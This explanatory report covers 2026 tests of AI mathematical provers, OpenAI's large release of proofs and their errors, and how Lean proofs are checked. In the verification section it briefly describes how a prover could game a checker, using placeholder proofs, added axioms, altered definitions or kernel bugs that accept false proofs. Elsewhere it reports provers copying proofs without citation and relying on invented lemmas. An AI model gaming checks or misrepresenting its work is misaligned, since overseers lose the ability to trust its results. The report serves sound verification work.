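For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Mathematicians again contributed ten problems with unpublished proofs, now up to eight pages long. In preliminary tests, several public models had 30 minutes for each candidate problem. The organizers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from the literature, and the models solved none of the remaining ten.

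Four systems then had 24 hours for the whole set, with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft, check and combine arguments. All four used publicly available models. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* lists Aletheia and the unreleased full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the systems that did not take part.

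Thirty experts refereed the anonymous proofs, two or three per proof. The editors then rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. The costs below are for computing.

| System | Passed | Total cost | Cost per problem | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $354 | $531 |
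| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $480 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $12 | $23 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $101 | $1,014 |

Momus relied on a Gemini model, and technical faults corrupted some of its calls. The other two harnesses relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as a single prompt to that model and passed one more problem. The extra spending also produced the most impressive proof of the round, for a problem on random processes that only ProofCouncil solved. This proof took a different route from the contributors' proof and gave a slightly stronger intermediate result.

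ProofCouncil's score is open to dispute. It returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's end. The other two systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro solved that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" correct answers.

### What a passing grade covered

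Problem 3 shows why a pass is hard to interpret. In this problem, several non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is counted with probability p, independently of the others. The expected total of the counted weights is therefore p. The task is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, both must count. This has probability p², which is less than p, so the claim fails. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must count. For p = 0.4, this has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is also less than p. The claim may well hold for every p up to 1/3, but the contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

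ProofCouncil ruled out the same ranges. It also proved the claim for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k with k at least 6. Its answer passed, although it missed the contributors' main idea and left most values of p undecided. The referees rejected the answers from the UCLA harness and ChatGPT, which both claimed to settle the whole range up to 1/3. Each answer relied on two lemmas that did not appear in the sources it cited, and ChatGPT's version of one would have implied a conjecture that is still open.

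The rules also guaranteed a correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Three systems passed problem 2, a question about Möbius bands, by adapting Richard Schwartz's proof of a related theorem. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. The reviewers noted that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this. The rule is sensible for measuring whether a prover can establish a statement, but the resulting pass rate makes the proofs look closer to publication than they are.

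In a few cases the referees disagreed about the mathematics. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact that is probably true but isn't in the literature. The referees debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions, and spent a lot of time trying to prove the fact themselves. The editors rejected the proof.

Most contributors had recorded how long the problem took them, or how long it would take a good graduate student. These times did not predict which problems the systems could solve:

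| Problem | Contributors' estimate of human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | two or three weeks for a graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random processes | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | four to five months, with earlier attempts | 2 of 3 |

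ChatGPT's proof for problem 6 cost $11, and the referees found it essentially flawless. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent part of their five months working out what to prove, so comparing that time with a prover's few minutes overstates the time saved. Still, the table suggests that applying a fixed speed-up to human hours is a poor way to forecast what a prover can do.

### The third round

First Proof (2026) published results from a third round on 14 October. Proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and a wrong answer could earn a negative score, while a blank earned zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring counts the burden of reading an incorrect proof as part of the result. It also warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

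ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36, or about $5 per correct solution, compared with $23 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. First Proof says both results were two problems better than in the previous round. For ProofCouncil, that would require a June score of seven, but the published verdicts show six passes.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the remaining scores. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5, submitted five proofs, three of them correct, and left the other five problems blank. A researcher who has to read every answer may prefer Siege to a system that scores higher but submits more wrong proofs. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none and cost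 about $2,000.

Citations improved but were still weak. The referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof can't show how provers do on unsolved problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has built several tests under the name FrontierMath. The original consists of hard questions with known answers that a program can check. A later set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has 50 unsolved problems that require finding a particular object, such as a graph or an algorithm. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of these have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026 it removed two because their checking programs did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

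FrontierMath Erdős, published in September 2026, requires a Lean proof or disproof instead. Of the 652 problems that were open on his website of Erdős problems, Thomas Bloom chose 65, looking for the hardest and most interesting ones, whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Some have more than one part, so there are 68 conjectures. Contributors to a public library had already formalized 50 of them. Epoch formalized the other 18 with AI, and Bloom checked that each statement matched the original problem.

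Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures. An attempt ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The models could run code, test their proofs in Lean and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. If every attempt had cost $300, the full run would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. But Astra's budget was actually larger than the other models' budgets, because Epoch metered it at an older model's price before OpenAI published the real one. Its failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.

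One of the two counted solutions was to problem 74, which is about colouring the dots of a network so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Suppose two colours are enough for any n dots once a limited number of the lines between them are removed. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly that limit grew with n. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough for the whole network if the limit grows slowly enough.

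The uncounted third solution settles what Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, from 1931. He wanted n whole numbers such that no two selections from them have the same sum, with the largest number as small as possible. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Earlier constructions had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes when n is large enough, although the proof doesn't show how large n must be.

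### Five solutions across all attempts

Epoch also gave the same version of Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
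| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two conjectures every time, three some of the time, and 63 never. Of those 63, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all. The 3% score therefore doesn't mean that Astra has a 3% chance on each problem, and most of the 63 may be far beyond it.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved. That is over four times the cost per conjecture in the main run, because the easiest conjectures were solved first and most of the extra money went on failed attempts. It is still cheap compared with paying a mathematician for the years already spent on some of these problems.

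Requiring proofs in Lean may make the scores too low, because a model could find an argument but fail to formalize it. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, though mathematicians might regard that as the definitive result on the conjecture. But Lean leaves little room for disputes like those in First Proof, and a false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it.

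### What "solved" means on the Erdős list

Bloom used to object to treating his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much attention they have received. "Open" on the site may only mean that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Finding those papers was useful because it spared people from working on solved problems, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new.

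A model can also write a proof itself for a problem that someone has already solved. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems on the list. Liu reports that one of them, number 397, was a question in a 2012 test to select China's olympiad team. A model may reproduce, without citation, a solution it saw in training, so even a correct proof with no references may not be a discovery.

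Original solutions differ in importance. Liu describes problem 728 as open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. Bloom says many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to familiar techniques. He sets three apart, including the unit distance conjecture, because they were famous and many earlier papers had addressed them.

A prover may also solve a different problem from the one Erdős meant. Problem 741 uses the word "density", the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share keeps fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish exact density, which exists only if the share settles, from upper and lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that one prover disproved the first part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open,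 so whether the first part counts as proved, disproved or open depends on which density is meant.

That prover attempted all 353 statements about Erdős problems then available in a public Lean library. It resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously solved, and the others included variants and separate parts. The prover therefore resolved 2.5% of the statements, which is different from the percentage of Erdős problems it solved.

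### The Gemini study

In December 2025 Google DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. They then graded the solutions that its verifier had accepted. The shares in the last column are of all 700:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions accepted by the verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates that people could clearly grade | 200 | 29% |
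| Technically correct solutions | 63 | 9% |
| Correct solutions to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

*From Solvers to Research* gives the same final split of the 13, with five apparently new solutions and eight already in the literature. Liu credits Aletheia with four solutions, not five.

Of the 200 graded candidates, 137 were fundamentally flawed although the verifier had accepted them. A verifier could produce this result without being very bad. If about a third of the 212 accepted proofs were correct and all the rejected ones were wrong, the verifier rejected some 490 of about 630 wrong proofs, or 77%. Most of the proofs it accepted were still wrong because wrong proofs far outnumbered correct ones.

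Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions solved the problem under an interpretation of its statement that Erdős had not intended, for example one that made it trivial. Better proof checking would not have removed these, since the proofs were correct. Rejecting them required someone who understood the purpose of the problem.

The 0.7% is also weak evidence about the most important open problems. The researchers concluded that the problems they settled had been open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A newer system might solve many more on the same list, but people would still need to separate new solutions from old ones and from misreadings.

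### Why solved problems are easier than open ones

GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's third round for about $4 each, while a pre-release version solved 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős with a budget of up to $300 per problem. The need to write in Lean explains part of this difference, but most of it probably comes from how the problems were chosen.

Every First Proof problem had a known proof of at most 12 pages, so existing methods were enough. An open problem may need a long proof or new theory, and it may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. When the answer is already known, the wording of a problem can also reveal part of it. Problem 2 in the second round was to prove that a certain quantity equals √3, so nobody had to find the number or work out whether the claim was true.

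Selection matters even if the prover gets no hints. Suppose that 100 questions come up in a field, of which 50 are routine and 50 are hard. People solve 45 of the routine questions and 5 of the hard ones. A prover can solve 80% of routine questions and 4% of hard ones, whether or not people have solved them:

| Questions | Routine | Hard | Expected solutions by the prover | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
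| Solved by people | 45 | 5 | 36.2 | 72% |
| Still open | 5 | 45 | 5.8 | 12% |

The prover is equally capable in both rows. It does worse on the open questions because people have already solved most of the easy questions. Its success rate would fall further if an expert selected only the hardest questions from the second row, as Bloom did for FrontierMath Erdős.

For the same reason, 3% is not a general success rate on open problems. Many open questions in ordinary research are less famous, and few people have tried to solve them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples its test conjectures at random rather than choosing them because they are famous or because somebody already has a proof.

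## One prover given about 4,000 open problems

OpenAI has run a much larger test than First Proof or FrontierMath Erdős, though not on a random sample. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts of results. No other release gives as good an idea of what happens when proofs become easy to produce. But the same company built the model, ran it and decided what to publish.

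### One prompt and three hours

Most of the tasks were to prove an open conjecture, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*. Dent reports in *OpenAI Just Posted Hundreds More Results On Major Math Problems* (2026) that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. This was simpler than the procedure for an earlier proof, in which OpenAI's prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, which Scientific American describes as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

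OpenAI used the same model for its Navier–Stokes proof. The company called it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

That average leaves out the attempts that produced nothing. If the model also spent three hours on each of the 3,628 problems that didn't yield a main result, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 main results. Failures may well take longer, since Astra's failed attempts on FrontierMath Erdős cost more than twice as much as its successes. At seven hours per failure, each main result would take about 71 hours.

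Even 71 hours is very little compared with the time people have spent on some of these problems. According to Root.cz, Jake Boggan worked for 24 years on a conjecture that the model has reportedly proved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT gave Scientific American a partial explanation for such cases, which is that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed.

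### Nine results per hundred problems

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "families". Each contains a main result, its consequences and sometimes an alternative proof, as Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* counts 377 new results within them. The yield depends on which of these one divides by 4,000:

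| What is counted | Number | Per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 | 18 |
| New results | 377 | 9.4 |
| Families | 372 | 9.3 |
| New results with a Lean proof, at 42% | about 158 | 4 |

The 9% is not a success rate, because a family might settle three problems on the list or only make progress on one. For example, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture includes an exact formula for elliptic curves. The News International reports that OpenAI claims to have proved the formula under certain conditions, so the general case remains open.

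OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The success rate therefore can't be calculated from the number of published families alone. If the model solved 600 problems, a rate of 15%, and OpenAI left out 300 of the solutions as minor and added 72 partial results, it would publish 372 families. It would publish the same number if the model solved 250 problems, a rate of 6%, and OpenAI published all the solutions along with 122 partial results.

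OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sources of the problems or the number from each field. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) lists results in algebra, number theory, topology, logic and theoretical computer science. The overall success rate could hide large differences between fields. If the model solved 300 of 1,000 combinatorics problems and 72 of the other 3,000, its success rates would be 30% and 2.4%, but its overall rate would still be about 9%.

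Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands according to the company. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes him saying that this is how open science works. With the full list, others could judge how hard the problems were and calculate a real success rate.

They would also have to judge how much each result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That is one reader's opinion of about 4% of the manuscripts, but it suggests that counting the results overstates what specialists gained.

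### The zeros of the zeta function

The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Each zero is a point in the plane, and the ones that matter lie in a vertical strip where the horizontal coordinate is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's center line, at 1/2. The closer a zero is to the edge of the strip, the larger the possible error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number.

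Mathematicians proved in 1896 that no zero lies on the edge. Until October they could rule out zeros only in a margin next to it, which narrowed further up the strip. OpenAI claims a margin of fixed width, with no zeros beyond 7/8 at any height. Because the zeros are symmetric about the middle line, there would be none below 1/8 either. Another manuscript proves a weaker version by a different method, with 11/12 in place of 7/8.

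For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, a boundary at 7/8 limits the error in estimating this number to about (10⁴⁰)^(7/8) = 10³⁵, or 0.1% of the count. The full Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about 10²⁰.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done this would immediately get a Fields Medal. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026), citing Quanta, reports that specialists who reviewed the proof broadly agreed by 19 October that it was correct. One of them, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, said that in a sense most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from it.

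This result is weaker evidence about what one prompt can do, because the work on the zeta function departed from OpenAI's standard procedure. kwnorton reports the departure in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* and adds that people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it more readable. The work also drew on techniques developed by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech. On 22 October, Dunn said he believed the manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

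Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded both manuscripts in November, because if every zero is on the line at 1/2, none are beyond 7/8. Part of OpenAI's work may still matter because, as Kontorovich noted, it would also rule out Siegel zeros. These hypothetical zeros of functions related to zeta would lie very close to the edge, and the Riemann hypothesis for zeta alone doesn't exclude them.

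### Unique games, Kakeya sets and matrices

OpenAI also claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose each dot in a network gets a number from 0 to 9, and each line between two dots carries a rule such as "the number at this end is 3 more than the number at the other end", with 0 following 9. If some choice of numbers satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. Once one dot has a number, the rules determine the numbers of all the dots connected to it, so ten tries are enough.

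This method fails if only 99% of the rules can hold at once, because one bad rule can make every number derived from it wrong. The conjecture says that, with enough numbers to choose from, it is at least as hard as 3-SAT to tell such networks from ones in which at most 1% of the rules can hold at once. It says the same for any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

Many theorems in computer science assume the conjecture. One concerns splitting a network's dots into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless there is also a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. A proof of the conjecture would remove that assumption from all these theorems. On 7 October, International Business Times Australia reported that mathematicians had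 not confirmed OpenAI's proof, so it is best treated as a claim.

Another claim concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. A disc of diameter 1 is one example, but Abram Besicovitch showed about a century ago that a Kakeya set in the plane can have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture is that every such set still has the same dimension as the space around it, even if it has no area or volume. Dimension can be measured by counting the small squares needed to cover a set. With squares of side 1/1000, a line segment of length 1 takes about 1,000, and a solid square of side 1 takes a million, or 1,000². The exponent of 1,000, here 1 or 2, is the dimension.

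Mathematicians proved this for the plane in the 1970s, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl announced a proof for three dimensions in 2025. Dent lists a claim about four dimensions among OpenAI's results. Outside experts had had less than a day to look at it when Dent's article appeared.

The News International also mentions a new bound for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. With the school method, doubling the side of the tables multiplies the work by 2³ = 8. The best earlier method lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, so doubling the side multiplied the work by about 5.2. OpenAI claims an exponent of 9/4, which would reduce that factor to about 4.8. These exponents describe how the work grows as the tables grow without limit, so the new bound wouldn't necessarily make any real computation faster.

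### Withdrawn and corrected manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and two other papers depended on the construction it used. The company also revised 14 manuscripts. Retraction Watch lists proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an obsolete citation among the changes.

Together these make up 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, counting only errors that somebody found within a day. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he expected more, and that he wasn't surprised one error had affected several papers. Publishing results in families carries this risk, because a mistake in one paper can also make the papers that rely on it wrong.

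Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's report of 29 November credits outside experts. Infobae also cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, who says that OpenAI corrected other papers because flaws had invalidated their conclusions.

Infobae, citing figures from OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. In October, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, which suggests that the other half were fully verified. The two figures probably measure different things, since the share with Lean proofs should have grown after October as OpenAI added more.

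About 42% of the 377 results have a Lean proof, which leaves about 220 without one. Nobody has measured what share of those 220 are seriously wrong, but if it were one in ten, 22 would fail. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Ten results for $2,000

OpenAI had already released ten results from an internal version of Astra at the beginning of August, all with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve main statements in Lean for a paper of 249 pages. A reader who trusts Lean therefore only has to check that these twelve statements correctly express the results. OpenAI's files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

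One of the ten concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In the plane, the conjecture covers convex shapes whose centre of gravity is the only point inside with whole-number coordinates. Such a shape can have an area of at most 4½. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches this limit, and its centre of gravity, (0, 0), is the only such point inside it. The conjectured maximum in n dimensions is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, which gives 4½ for n = 2. OpenAI says its result determines the maximum in every dimension.

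According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the "total number of tokens" that the model used to solve the problems cost roughly $2,000. Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies charge. The figure covers all ten problems, so the average is about $200 each. Scientific American and Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* also report it as a total, but Willison, in *1st August 2026*, understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem.

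The $200 is the price of finding a solution to a problem that the model is already known to be able to solve. OpenAI calculated it at the rates for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure excludes the work of the people who prepared the manuscripts with the model, and the translation into Lean. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. If the model had failed on 90 others at $200 each, the total would have been $20,000, or $2,000 per result.

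On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's two counted solutions also cost little more than $200 each, but about $44,000 each with failed attempts included. Bloom had picked unusually hard problems for that test, so the August results probably cost less than $44,000 each when failures are counted, but surely more than $200.

### Credit for earlier work

OpenAI initially said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that several mathematicians objected. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University studies how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, a problem on which OpenAI had improved the best upper bound. He says OpenAI's proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as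 its own. He considers this research misconduct.

The other complaint concerns group theory. A group is "sofic" if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as you like. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's paper constructs one that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but he and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

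Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blames the company's publicity for the claim of no progress. OpenAI told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company changed the wording of the announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

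The missing credit affects what we can conclude about the model, not whether the proofs are correct. If people had recently made useful progress on a problem, it may have been closer to a solution than its age suggests. As with the unit distance conjecture, the model seems to have been good at combining ideas already in the literature.

### Nobody outside can repeat the run

Dent reports that Sutherland objected to the October release because nobody can replicate the work of an unreleased model. OpenAI also kept the prompts private. A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, had recommended that companies publish the prompts and the name of the model. Boursorama notes that OpenAI followed only some of the group's recommendations, including those to give the computing cost and the number of problems attempted.

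This matters less for the proofs than for claims about speed. Anyone who knows the field can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the model received about 4,000 problems, that one prompt was usually enough and that an average result took three hours of computing. They also can't test whether the model would solve the same problem again, which Astra did not always do on FrontierMath Erdős. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release of the model, which would let others run such tests.

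### Who posed the questions

If Root.cz's description is right, people had already posed the 4,000 problems, and the model only had to answer them. Even if each of the 372 families fully settled a different problem, more than 3,600 would remain, so the model was far from running out of problems. The run also didn't test whether the model can find good problems itself.

However, some of the questions may have come from the model. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model poses problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, as Infobae reported in November. If the mathematicians are right, the model also did some of the conjecturing, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without seeing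 the prompts.

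## Checking machine-made proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it or, if it is in Lean, by running a checker over the files. Expert reading is slow, and for many results only a few people know the field well enough to check them. But a good reader also notices missing citations and simplifies the argument, as nine mathematicians did with the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. A formal checker can go through millions of lines in minutes and checks every step, including those that look routine, but it certifies only the statement as written in the file.

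Even experts sometimes want a formal check of their own work. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized the proof, which needed only minor corrections. They finished in July 2022 after about a year and a half, longer than most refereeing takes. AI systems now formalize proofs much faster, so formally checking new results has become realistic.

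Having a computer check a proof can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but the statement that a person has to check is short. The essay also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof made by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them:

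1. Does the formal statement match the one people meant?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

No tool can tell whether a formal statement is the intended one, so a person has to read it, along with any definitions it uses. In May, for example, a few days after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a company called Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had formalized the whole paper. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he reports that he and Thomas Browning read the code and found that it proved that a deep theorem of number theory implies the disproof, but did not prove the theorem itself. Number theorists accept that theorem, so the result was not in doubt, but the company's description suggested that Lean had checked more than it had.

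Lean checks whether the code compiles, meaning that it processes every file without an error. Code that compiles can still have gaps in the proof. If a prover writes the word "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean gives a warning and carries on. A prover can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025) told other Lean users that an axiom may be acceptable if it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

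A tool called Comparator checks whether the code proves the right statement. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem matches it, definitions included, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Without such a check, a file could define "prime" to mean any whole number above zero. Goldbach's conjecture would then look the same but have a one-line proof, since every n is 1 + (n − 1). Rute described Comparator in December 2025 as in beta at best. Lean's timeline lists Comparator's launch as June 2026.

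Kernel bugs are rare but do occur. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* relays the Lean developers' account of one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and the bug made the kernel accept it. The developers posted a fix an hour after someone reported the cause. An unrelated bug had also let the false proof pass a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel written by a different programmer in another language.

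Buzzard recommends Comparator's stricter "paranoid" mode for this last question, and people also check proofs with several kernels. If two kernels each accept one false proof in a thousand and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But lean4lean, another checker, shared the July bug because the relevant part copies the official kernel's method. A capable AI system could also search for a false proof that several checkers would all accept.

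Another precaution is to look for code that doesn't belong in a proof. Later in 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled it, ran the standard checks and asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it listed and found that they only defined a convenient shorthand.

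Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run the tests for the third and fourth questions on many of OpenAI's October results.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

A much larger test came eight days later, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, with a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Many news reports repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called this a joke and apologized, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

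Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. That would be a serious obstacle for ordinary referees, who can usually ask an author what a step means. Reading the code at one minute per line would also take a person about 160 working years.

The statement, by contrast, is short, and people had written it before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the version in Mathlib:

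```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In English, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathematicians have long known that the zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, so −2 would be a counterexample if the statement didn't exclude them. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one that has no mathematical meaning.

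Using Mathlib's statement meant that neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen what counted as success. Volunteers then worked through the checks:

| Question | How people checked it | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the right statement? | They read Mathlib's definitions | It is the classical hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | They built all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | They ran two comparison tools and listed the axioms | Exact match, with only Lean's three standard axioms |
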